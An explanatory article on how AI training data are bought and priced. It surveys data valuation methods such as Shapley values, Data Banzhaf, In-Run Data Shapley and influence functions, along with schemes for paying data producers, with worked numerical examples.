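# Pricing Training Data: Valuation Methods, the Economics of Social Data, and Pay for Data Producers

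## How training data are bought, and why they are hard to price

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, which may be web pages, photographs, driving footage, medical scans, or answers that a specialist wrote for the purpose. Most of these examples come from people. A *data producer* is a person whose writing, images, labels, judgements or behaviour become training data. An *intermediary* is a firm, such as a publisher, social network, data broker or labelling company, that collects data from producers and sells or licenses the data to others.

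Developers of large models have used much of the public internet and now also buy data from private sources. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists licences from content owners, brokers such as LexisNexis, and marketplaces such as Datarade and AWS Marketplace, alongside artificially generated "synthetic" data. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) report that the largest deals run to hundreds of millions of dollars. They find that there is no standard price and that buyers and sellers negotiate most deals privately and one at a time. Data are hard to price partly because of how developers build models and partly because of the economic properties of data.

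### The four pricing points

*Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes building a model as a pipeline that runs from collecting data to serving customers. Someone has to set a price at four points along it.

A developer without its own data starts by buying *raw data*. The seller may be a company with spare records, a broker that has combined several sources, or an individual. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) reports that Wayve, which develops self-driving software, adds datasets from fleet partners and carmakers to the footage from its own vehicles. Some markets have one buyer and many small sellers, as when an organisation pays phone owners for sensor readings.

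Many models also need *labels*. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "contains a pedestrian" for a photograph. Developers buy labels from crowd workers or from the outsourcing firms that employ them. OpenAI, for example, hired Sama to label text for a classifier that detects harmful content in ChatGPT. It is hard to design a fee that rewards effort. If every task earns the same amount, a worker makes the most money by answering at random, and the developer will struggle to notice because it doesn't already know the right answers. In a newer arrangement, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call commissioning, labs buy raw data and labels together. A company such as Mercor pays experts, typically by the hour, to create material to an AI lab's specification, so the lab pays for the production of new data rather than for data that already exist.

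Sometimes no single owner holds enough data, so several owners, such as a group of hospitals, train one model together. The group sells the model or its use and must decide each owner's share of the income. In *federated learning*, the owners can train the model without showing one another their records, because each keeps its data on its own computers. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) describes a platform that uses this method to meet buyers' requests for models without holding any seller's raw data. Equal shares would be simple, but they may drive away the owners whose data help most.

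The last product is the *finished model*, which its owner sells to firms and individuals who lack the skill or computing power to train their own. They buy the whole model or pay for each use. Buyers can judge a model more easily than a dataset because they can check its accuracy on a few test cases. The owner's worry is that a customer might combine several cheap, deliberately degraded versions into a model as good as the expensive one, or buy enough predictions to train a close imitation.

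Money links the four points. The amount customers will pay for a model limits how much its maker can spend on data, and that spending in turn affects the model's price.

### Value, price and compensation

*Data valuation* gives a data point or a dataset a score for its worth to a stated task, and the score need not be in money. Most scores rest on a *utility function*, a rule U that gives every possible set of training data S a number U(S), usually the performance of the model trained on S. The *marginal contribution* of a contributor i to a set S is the rise in utility when i's data join the set:

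U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays is right 50% of the time by guessing, 80% after training on clinic A's scans, 78% after training on clinic B's, and 84% after training on both. Clinic B's marginal contribution is 28 points if its scans are added first, but the same scans add only 4 points if A's are already in. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a contributor's marginal contribution over all the orders in which contributors could join, which gives B 16 points here.

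The *price* is what the buyer pays, and *compensation* is the part that reaches the producer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record a deal in which HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the fee evenly with authors, so the price was $5,000 and the compensation was $2,500. Neither figure measures how much a title improved a model.

Even a good valuation would not settle the price. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (Zhang, Beltrán and Liu, 2023) places the price between the least an owner will accept and the most a consumer of data will pay. If an owner would accept $10,000 for a dataset and a buyer expects to earn $100,000 from it, they could agree on any price in between. There may also be no price that both would accept. Sellers tend to think of the effort they spent and buyers of the profit they expect, and *Data Market Platforms* (Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam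 and Franklin, 2020) notes that nothing guarantees the two will meet. *Theory-guided relational learning for data product pricing* (2026) reports that some recent schemes for language-model data convert valuation scores directly into payments to sellers. Whoever sets the conversion rate is then choosing how to divide the gain between buyer and seller, and the score does not determine that choice.

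A sale can also benefit or harm people who took no part in it, an effect economists call an *externality*. If a developer buys exclusive rights to a dataset, its rivals lose access, and any people the dataset describes may lose privacy. When one person's data help a buyer make predictions about someone else, the effect on that other person is a *data externality*.

### Four ways in which data differ from ordinary goods

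In a competitive market, the price of an ordinary good tends towards the cost of making one more unit. For data, that cost is close to zero. A firm may spend millions filming streets, but it can then copy the footage for almost nothing. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of a copy, nobody would recover the cost of filming. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued more generally that when information costs nothing to pass on, society makes the best use of it by giving it away, but free distribution gives nobody a reason to produce it.

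Data are also *nonrival*, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. *Valuing Data* (Konialidis, 2024), a paper for the International Valuation Standards Council, gives the example of firms that survey the seabed for oil. These firms collect readings under contract to one oil company and then sell the same readings to others. A tenth customer takes no readings away from the first, so there is no fixed stock to ration, and scarcity cannot set the price. Sellers can, however, create scarcity by contract, and exclusive licences do cost more. Some uses of data also spoil them. For example, a benchmark, which is a standard test for models, loses its value for everyone when its questions leak into training data.

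A dataset's value can also depend on who is buying it. One early formula that Cong and colleagues review sets the price as a fixed cost plus a weighted sum of features such as age, accuracy and volume. Castro Fernandez and colleagues object that these features have no value apart from a task. Newer data usually seem better, for example, but an analyst studying a past year needs the old data.

Even for a single task, a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. Huang and colleagues give the example of two companies that each own a classifier for screening a chatbot's responses. Both classifiers are right 70% of the time. Given 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, classifier A wrongly blocks 20 safe ones and lets 40 harmful ones through, while classifier B wrongly blocks 16 and lets 44 through. New data that eliminated every wrongful block but no other errors would raise A's accuracy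 by 10 percentage points and B's by 8.

A dataset's value also depends on how the buyer uses it. For example, a dataset might correct 55% of wrongful blocks and all misses. Adding it to A as it stands brings accuracy to 95.5%. But A's owner can first reset the classifier to let everything through. The classifier alone is then right only half the time, but all its errors are misses, which the new data correct completely, so the combined model reaches 100%. A seller who worked from A's present error rates would estimate the gain at 25.5 percentage points, when the buyer can get 30.

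The fourth difference is that giving a buyer the data to test also lets the buyer copy them. The buyer could find out what a dataset is worth by training on it and measuring the gain, but would need the data to do so. This problem has its own literature.

### The inspection problem

In Arrow's classic statement of the problem, a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow was writing about inventions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think the problem is worse for data, because inspecting a dataset gives the buyer a perfect copy, whereas inspecting most goods gives only knowledge of them. Inspecting the files also does not show whether the seller's licences and consents are valid.

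If sellers respond by showing nothing, buyers can't tell good data from bad and will offer a price based on average quality. Owners of the best data then get a poor deal and leave the market, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains. This lowers the quality of the data still on sale, a problem economists call adverse selection.

*Try Before You Buy* (2020) surveyed 75 data marketplaces and found that in almost all of them, buyers had to decide based on a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. Buyers must also choose among combinations, because datasets overlap and complement one another. With N datasets there are 2^N possible purchases, which for 20 datasets is over a million. Many buyers rely on the seller's reputation instead. According to *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), buyers of medical data treat a hospital's rank as a sign of the quality of its records. This is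 reasonable for buyers, but it puts little-known clinics with excellent records at a disadvantage.

Several remedies let a buyer learn something about the data without taking a copy. Some marketplaces, such as Battlefin and Otonomo, offer a sandbox where buyers can work with the real data but cannot download them (*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models*, 2022). *SecDVA* (2026) proposes a cryptographic version for cases where the buyer has a model and a private test set, the seller has a dataset, and neither will show the other anything before the sale. Buyers can also check quality after delivery. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) designs an auction in which sellers state the quality of their data and the buyer tests that claim on what they deliver. A stricter test reduces what a seller gains by exaggerating.

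Sellers may have good reason to withhold free samples of their data. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, model a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity from noisy measurements. The buyer needs more measurements when the data are noisier, and buys a number proportional to the noise it expects. A seller who proves that its data are clean is therefore more likely to win the sale but sells less, and a seller whose samples turn out badly loses the sale. Under some conditions, every seller offers no samples. With enough competitors, however, all of them give away as many samples as the rules allow, because a seller who holds back will probably lose the sale to a rival who doesn't.

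The model assumes that buyers use the samples only to judge quality and do not keep them. It therefore assumes that sellers have some protection against copying, when the lack of that protection caused the problem. Arrow recognized that the paradox would disappear if sellers could retain property rights in the use of information, but he doubted that any law could secure those rights completely.

### Three methods of appraisal

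Professional valuers have three standard ways of putting a figure on an asset, and Konialidis considers how each would work for data.

The *cost method* values an asset by what it would cost to produce or replace. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaDaDa*, reject it for data because copying is nearly free. Their objection applies better to copies than to originals, since the *replacement cost*, the cost of producing an equally useful dataset from scratch, can be high even when copies are cheap. Konialidis raises two difficulties that are harder to avoid. First, data lose value at uneven rates. A single satellite image loses much of its value when a newer one arrives, while a series of images over time may keep it. Second, companies fold their spending on data into general overheads, so an outside valuer often cannot find the cost.

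Under the *income method*, the valuer estimates the future earnings that an asset will bring and converts them into today's money. Data earn money in combination with software, staff and brands, so it is hard to separate out their share. For example, some shops give discounts to customers who hand over personal data. To work out what the data earned, a valuer would have to know how much those customers would have bought anyway. A dataset can also bring in different sums in different uses, and its owner can sell it many times.

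The remaining method, which Sun and colleagues favour, is *comparable sales*, or valuing an asset by what similar ones have sold for. They gathered listings for 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces. Only 4,929 of these (30.5%) had an explicit price above zero. Another 6,706 were free, and 4,510 required the buyer to negotiate. On the Zhejiang exchange in China, 99.4% of products had an explicit price, while none did on the Shanghai exchange. The listed prices are also only asking prices, which may not be what anyone has paid. Even an actual sale price would reflect what data the buyer already held, so it is an uncertain guide to what the next buyer should pay.

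### Five views of what data should cost

Since none of these methods yields an agreed figure, people disagree about what training data should cost, and their answers fall into five groups. Some would have developers pay contributors for what their data add to the model. Others would let the price be whatever buyers are willing to pay. A third group would base the price on the producer's work and loss of privacy. Some economists want a price that accounts for what each person's data reveal about other people, and a fifth group holds that developers should pay nothing. They disagree largely about whether anyone can measure contributions well enough to base payments on them, whether people sell their data too cheaply, and who has received the money so far.

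## Paying contributors for what their data adds to a model

People who work on a joint project often think it fair to divide the proceeds by what each person added. This rule also has practical advantages for training data. It pays the most for data the model lacks and nothing for data that make no difference, and it adjusts to the buyer's purpose because it measures the gain on the buyer's own task. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, had a real case in mind: a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records. A buyer selects a group of patients, trains a model on their records and pays a sum to be divided among them. With equal shares, a patient with a rare condition, whose record the model needs, would earn no more than the thousandth patient with a common one.

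A single marginal contribution is not enough to determine a contributor's payment, because its size depends on whose data are already in the set, as with the two clinics' scans.

### Near-identical data and the leave-one-out value

Suppose that three writers, A, B and C, supply text for a model. A and B write about the same subject in nearly the same way, and C writes about something else. A model with no text scores zero on the developer's test. The other scores are:

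- A alone, B alone, or A and B together: 60
- C alone: 40
- C with A, with B, or with both: 100

The simplest measure is the *leave-one-out value*, which is one person's marginal contribution when everyone else's data are included. Without A, the model has the text of B and C and still scores 100, so A's leave-one-out value is 0, and so is B's. C's value is 100 − 60 = 40. A developer who paid by this measure would pay C for 40 points and pay A and B nothing, although their subject accounts for the other 60.

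Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that duplicates are a practical problem for leave-one-out valuation because they are common in machine-learning datasets. They add that leave-one-out values can fall close to zero when there are many sources, because removing any one of them hardly changes the model.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, instead averages each writer's marginal contribution over all six joining orders:

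| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **40** |

Whichever of A and B joins first gets 60, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 30.

Bargaining might not produce this result. A developer who already has B's text loses nothing by turning A away, and could use each writer's offer to push down the other's price. Supporters of Shapley payments have to hold that A deserves 30 even though the developer could do without A, a claim they base on a set of axioms.

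### The four axioms

Let N be the set of all n contributors, let U be the utility function, with U = 0 when there are no data, and let φ_i be the amount that contributor i receives. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The amounts add up to the value of the whole, U(N).
- **Symmetry.** If i and j add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, then φ_i = φ_j.
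- **Null player.** If i adds nothing to any set, then φ_i = 0.
- **Linearity.** If U is the sum of two utility functions, each contributor's amount is the sum of the amounts under the two.

The rule is:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of contributors that leaves out i. The term |S| is the number of contributors in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The rule averages i's marginal contributions over all sets of a given size, then averages those results over all sizes. For example, writer A adds 60 to the empty set. A adds 0 to B's text and 60 to C's, for an average of 30. A adds 0 to B's and C's texts combined. The average of 60, 30 and 0 is 30, as in the table.

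Symmetry and the null-player condition are hard to reject because they require only equal pay for equal contributions and no pay for no contribution. Efficiency means the scores can be used to divide a budget exactly. Leave-one-out values fail this condition because they add up to only 40 of the 100 points. Linearity is less obviously about fairness, but it is convenient because a developer that uses one model for both translation and coding can calculate the shares for each use separately and add them up.

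Anyone who accepts the four conditions must accept the formula, but can still disagree about what the utility function U should measure, since the conditions don't specify it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced the name "Data Shapley" for this use of the formula. They stress that a value holds only for a particular learning algorithm, performance measure and set of other data.

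### Estimating the values

The formula requires the utility of every possible set of contributors, and finding each utility normally means training and testing a model. Three writers form only eight sets, but a thousand patients form 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Shapley* that exact calculation for arbitrary utility functions is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems with no known fast general method.

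Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate Shapley values by *permutation sampling*. They put the contributors in a random order, add their data one at a time, retrain the model after each addition and record the change in performance. They repeat this with new random orders and average the changes for each contributor. The average approaches the true Shapley value as the number of orders grows.

The number of orders can be very large. Jia and colleagues give a standard bound: to keep every contributor's error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

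(r² / 2ε²) × log(2n/δ)

orders, where r is the range over which marginal contributions can vary. For 1,000 patients, a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 53,000 orders. Each order takes 1,000 training runs, which makes 53 million in total. The bound assumes the worst case, so fewer orders may do in practice. But an error of 0.01 is also generous. If the best possible score is 1, the average patient's value is at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error.

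Ghorbani and Zou save time by *truncation*. Late in an order, the model already has most of the data, so the next person's data barely change it. Once performance comes within a set tolerance of the full model's performance, their algorithm stops training and assigns a contribution of zero to everyone left in that order. They base the tolerance on how much the score varies when they resample the test cases, since smaller differences are noise. A version for neural networks uses less computation by making a single pass through the data and crediting each example with the change in performance after its update.

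Their experiments suggest that the scores reflect data quality. They mislabeled some examples in three datasets (emails, flowers and clothing), then inspected the data from the lowest score to the highest. This found the wrong labels sooner than inspecting the data in order of leave-one-out value. With two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as checking at random.

Another experiment used health records from UK Biobank, a large British medical database, to predict who would later receive a cancer diagnosis. Removing the patients with the lowest values improved the predictions, and removing those with the highest values made them worse. When Ghorbani and Zou scored the 22 health centres that had collected the data, Nottingham's value for predicting colon cancer was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a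 diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Nottingham may therefore have scored badly because its patients were unusual, even if its records were accurate. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly according to their values, which leave out factors such as privacy. They recommend the method mainly for understanding data.

### An exact method for nearest-neighbour models

One family of models allows an exact and fast calculation. A *K-nearest-neighbour* classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking at the K stored examples most similar to it. Jia and colleagues define utility as the fraction of those K neighbours that have the right label. They number the n training examples from the nearest to the test case (1) to the farthest (n), and let c_i equal 1 if example i has the right label and 0 otherwise. They prove that the Shapley values follow from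 two lines, starting with the farthest example and working inwards:

φ_n = c_n / n

φ_i = φ_(i+1) + [(c_i − c_(i+1)) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

With K = 1 and three examples, where the nearest and farthest are right and the middle one is wrong, the farthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. The middle example's value is negative because it replaces a right answer with a wrong one in only one joining order, when the farthest comes first and the middle one second.

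The shortcut works because only a few neighbours affect each answer, so most marginal contributions are zero or follow a simple pattern. Sorting the examples by distance takes most of the computing time. For a set of ten million photographs, the exact calculation took about 203 seconds per test image, and an approximate search for the nearest neighbours cut that to 44 seconds. When each seller owns many examples, the calculation takes longer, and its running time grows with the number of sellers raised to the power K, where K is the number of neighbours used for each answer.

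Jia and colleagues also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier can be about as accurate as a standard statistical one when a neural network first processes the images. A developer might therefore use the quick calculation to estimate what data contributes to a slower model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that this measures contributions to a different learning process, which may not match what the data contributed to the model the developer sells.

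Yang and colleagues extend the idea to other models in which only part of the data affects each answer. In a decision tree, for example, only the training examples that end up in the same branch as the test case matter. Restricting the calculation to such examples, and never training twice on the same set, greatly reduces the number of training runs. This approach is less useful for large neural networks, because any training example may affect any output.

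### Changing the weights: Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

The Shapley value gives every set size equal weight, but researchers who want to rank data rather than pay for it have tried other weights. *Beta Shapley*, which Kwon and Zou introduced in 2022, takes its weights from a beta distribution. The user can choose one that favours small sets, in which one more example makes a noticeable difference. *Data Banzhaf*, which Wang and Jia introduced in 2023, gives every individual set equal weight, so medium sizes count most because most sets are medium-sized. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) describes both methods as designed to improve rankings for selecting data, and the Shapley value itself as the important one for fair compensation.

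These rules give up efficiency, so the amounts no longer need to add up to the value of the whole. Suppose a fourth writer, D, joins the example with text nearly identical to that of A and B. The Shapley value splits their 60 points three ways, so A, B and D get 20 each and C still gets 40. Under Data Banzhaf, A adds 60 points only to sets that contain neither B nor D. Those are a quarter of the sets, so A gets 15. B and D also get 15 each, and C gets 40. The total is 85, which leaves 15 points unassigned. A developer could scale the amounts up to total 100, but C's share would then be 47% instead of 40%.

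This example also contradicts Ghorbani and Zou's claim that symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity determine the Shapley formula up to a constant multiplier. Data Banzhaf meets all three conditions, but it gives A three quarters of the Shapley amount and C the full amount, so the two formulas differ by more than a constant multiplier. The argument that fairness allows only one rule therefore also requires efficiency.

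### Scoring data during a single training run

Retraining even a modest language model thousands of times is infeasible. Training also involves chance, such as the order in which examples appear, so the same data can produce different models. Methods based on retraining estimate what data contribute to such models on average, but a contributor might want to know what their data added to one particular model. *In-Run Data Shapley*, a method that Wang, Mittal and colleagues propose, scores contributions to a particular model while the developer trains it.

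The method uses the fact that training consists of many small steps. At step t, the model has parameters w_t, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The training program takes a small batch of examples and measures the model's *loss* ℓ on each, a number that is higher when the model predicts worse. It also computes each example's *gradient* ∇ℓ, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

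w_(t+1) = w_t − η_t Σ_z ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

The sum covers every example z in the batch, and the learning rate η_t sets the size of the step.

The derivation starts by giving each step its own utility function. Let v be a validation example, which is a piece of text that the developer keeps aside for testing. The utility of a set S of examples from the batch is the fall in the loss on v that would follow if only S took part in the step:

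U_t(S) = ℓ(w_t, v) − ℓ(w_t − η_t Σ_(z in S) ∇ℓ(w_t, z), v)

Wang, Mittal and colleagues write this difference with its terms reversed, but counting a fall in loss as a gain gives helpful data a positive score.

Because each step is small, a first-order *Taylor expansion*, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives a good estimate of the change in loss. It multiplies the gradient at v by the change in the parameters:

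U_t(S) ≈ η_t Σ_(z in S) ∇ℓ(w_t, v) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

The dot between the two gradients stands for the *dot product*, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The estimated utility is now a sum with one term for each example, so an example adds the same amount to every set. That amount is its Shapley value for the step, which can therefore be computed without averaging over sets.

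By linearity, the values from separate steps add up. An example's score for the whole run is:

φ_z ≈ Σ_t η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, v) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

The sum covers the steps in which z was in the batch. For several validation examples, the developer adds up the scores for each.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, the gradient at v is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and the batch holds two texts with gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The first text scores 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, because learning from it also improves the prediction of v. The second scores 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. Together they should lower the loss on v by about 0.1.

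A more exact version adds a second-order term for how the examples in a batch interact. This term usually lowers the scores of similar texts in the same batch, much as A and B share their 60 points. On GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the simple version generally estimated the change in loss to within 10%, and the more exact one to within 4%.

Computing a separate gradient for every text would make training many times slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this by calculating the dot products of gradients without building the gradients themselves. In a typical layer, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists that the training program has already computed, and the dot product of two gradients can be calculated directly from these lists. Training with first-order scores then takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and second-order scores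 roughly double the time.

The scores take little computation because they only divide up the improvement in this run. Every step starts from the actual parameters, which everyone's earlier data have already shaped. The scores therefore do not show how good the model would have been if a contributor had been absent from the start, which is what the table for A, B and C compares.

### What the GPT-2 study found

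Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, with copyrighted material removed. In one experiment, they scored every text in about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data by how much it helped the model predict a validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative scores, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered the collection for quality. When retrained without those texts, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

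The improvement on retraining is good evidence that the scores are informative, but it does not show that 16% of the Pile is bad text. Some of the texts were of low quality, while others may have scored below zero only because they differed from the validation set. A writer with an unusual subject could lose money under such a scheme because of the developer's choice of validation set.

Another experiment asked whether a text still earns credit when a later text covers the same ground in different words. Wang, Mittal and colleagues chose texts from the training data, had GPT-4 rewrite them to varying degrees and used the results as validation examples. They then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to predicting each one. For comparison, they also ranked them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words. The table shows the average rank of the original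 text, where 1 is the highest:

| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley (second-order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one case, the original was a Wikipedia article about a band's new musicians, and the new text was a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. The two share very few words, so BM25 ranks the original far down the list, while In-Run Data Shapley ranks it near the top. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners of training data deserve compensation even when a model's output does not resemble their work.

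The experiment supports the factual part of that conclusion better than the moral part. It shows that a text can help a model predict other writing on the same theme. But GPT-4 wrote the new texts, so the study measured how well GPT-2 could predict them, not where GPT-2's own output came from. A rank of 142 also means that 141 texts ranked above the original, and a rank does not show a text's share of the credit. Whether anyone should pay for such help depends on how one views ordinary learning, since human writers also learn from work they do not copy.

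For a validation text about mathematics, scientific papers contributed far more than their share of the Pile would suggest. Contributions also changed during training. General web pages helped in the first few steps, perhaps because the model learned basic grammar from them, but their value soon turned negative and then settled near zero.

The method requires the developer to choose the validation texts before training, or to save copies of the model along the way. The formula also assumes the simple update rule shown above, but most developers use Adam, which adjusts each step using earlier gradients. The GPT-2 study used the simple rule as an approximation. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a matching formula that replaces each text's raw gradient with the direction in which Adam would move the parameters.

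### Influence functions

The influence function in the table is an older and more widely used tool. It estimates a leave-one-out value without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea decades ago, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The formula starts from the finished model:

influence of z on v = ∇ℓ(w, v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

This resembles one term of the In-Run score. The difference is H, the *Hessian*, a table of how the gradients change as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for how the rest of the training data would partly make up for the removal of z.

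Influence functions need only the finished model, so a developer can apply them to questions that come up after training. But they estimate the leave-one-out value, which is a poor basis for pay when contributors' data overlaps. They also don't account for when each text was used in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two identical texts get the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. Developers often train large language models on each text only once, so timing can matter a great deal.

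One way to measure a text's effect on a model is to estimate what would happen if the text were missing from the exact step that used it and training then carried on as before. In a model with 410 million parameters, influence measured this way was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again towards the end. Influence also depends on what comes later, so an early text about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar texts follow it. A payment scheme based on this measure would be accurate about the particular run, but two writers with equally good texts could earn different sums because the training program happened to shuffle one text into the low-influence middle period.

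### How far the methods had scaled by late 2026

Researchers can now apply gradient-based scoring to very large models, though usually for only a small part of the training data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several such methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four processors. Each speed test scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Scoring all the training data takes a lot of computation even for much smaller models, so *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares three influence methods on GPT-2-sized models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, scores only a sample of the training text.

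Checking whether the scores are accurate requires the retraining that the methods are meant to avoid. *STRIDE* (2026) reports such a check for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the largest trained on 18.2 billion tokens. For each model size, the paper used 256 subsets of the training data to test how well each method predicted the performance of models trained on them. For two simple measures of text similarity, the correlation between predicted and actual results was below 0.1. The paper's own method, also called STRIDE, predicted results better than all the earlier ones and ran more than ten times faster than the best of them. *GRASP* (2026) also aims to predict the effects of whole subsets, and describes earlier large-scale work as better suited to finding individual influential examples. The effect of a subset matters more for payment, because a publisher or a group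 of writers supplies many texts at once.

No method has become standard. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), no method did best on every task in DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark that includes selecting training data and tracing facts to their sources. Shapley methods have spread further in *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several examples, including one that calculates values on a simpler model and transfers them to a larger one. Contributors may also find it hard to check what they receive. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether people without technical training could use such results, since a score that reflects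 a model's inner workings may mean nothing to the writer whose text was scored.

Even perfect scores would give very small sums to most contributors in a large pool. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study how one owner's value changes as more owners join. They assume that utility changes smoothly with the mix of data and that the other owners are random draws from one population. With I owners in total, owner i's value is then close to:

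(n_i / n̄) × c_i × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

The first factor is the size of i's dataset compared with the average. The second, c_i, measures how far i's data differ from everyone else's in a direction that improves the model. The last factor shrinks roughly as log(I)/I, from about 0.0075 for a thousand owners to 0.000014 for a million, which cuts the value by a factor of about 520.

The formula favours people with large and distinctive datasets. If an owner's data resemble the average, c_i is zero, leaving only a smaller remainder. Since c_i compares each owner with the average, these leading terms also cancel across the population, so some owners gain because others pull the model in a less useful direction. The Shapley value therefore seems better suited to dividing money among a few large rights holders than among millions of individuals.

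### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues design a payment scheme for the case with few owners. A user pays for a picture or a piece of text, and the scheme divides the fee among the copyright owners whose work helped to make that output possible. A generated picture has no right answer, so accuracy cannot serve as the utility. They use the probability that a model would produce the same output x. If p_S is the probability for a model trained on the works of the owners in S, and p_∅ is the probability for a base model trained without any of the owners' works, the utility is:

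U(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]

With base-2 logarithms, contributions are measured in bits. If one artist's paintings make a picture eight times as likely, they add 3 bits. If a second artist's paintings then double that likelihood, they add 1 bit. If these contributions are the same whichever artist joins first, the Shapley values are 3 and 1. The *Shapley Royalty Share* is each owner's value divided by the total, so the artists receive 75% and 25% of the fee. The scheme treats negative values as zero.

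Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the idea on art, with Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the four owners. They started from a base model that had seen other artists' paintings and fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four painters' works. When a generated picture was in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. When a prompt asked for a mixture of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the scheme rewarded the painters whose styles the picture blended. A test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google gave similar results for single brands.

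In the text experiment, five sections of the Pile represented the data owners, and the model had 410 million parameters. When the output was a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, followed by full medical papers. Wikipedia had a small positive value, while the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which is not in English, had a negative value.

These tests show that the scheme can recognise an obvious source, but they are easy because there are only four or five owners, each with a distinctive style or subject. The results are less reassuring for outputs that belong to none of the owners. When the model drew logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, whose designs none of the four brands had supplied, the scheme divided the royalty almost equally among the four. Wang, Deng and colleagues regard this as sensible because no owner gets an undue share, but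 the null-player condition suggests that owners who add nothing should receive nothing. The scheme pays them because it converts values into percentages, which add up to 100 however small the values are. For simple mathematics problems, every text source except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value, so Wikipedia would collect most of the fee.

Wang, Deng and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. The efficiency condition guarantees that the values add up to the total number of bits, but nobody knows how many dollars a bit is worth. They note that efficiency loses its meaning once the scheme uses only ratios, and that rules such as Data Banzhaf may then be just as suitable. This weakens the claim that only one rule is fair. The scheme also does not prevent owners from raising their shares by copying their own files.

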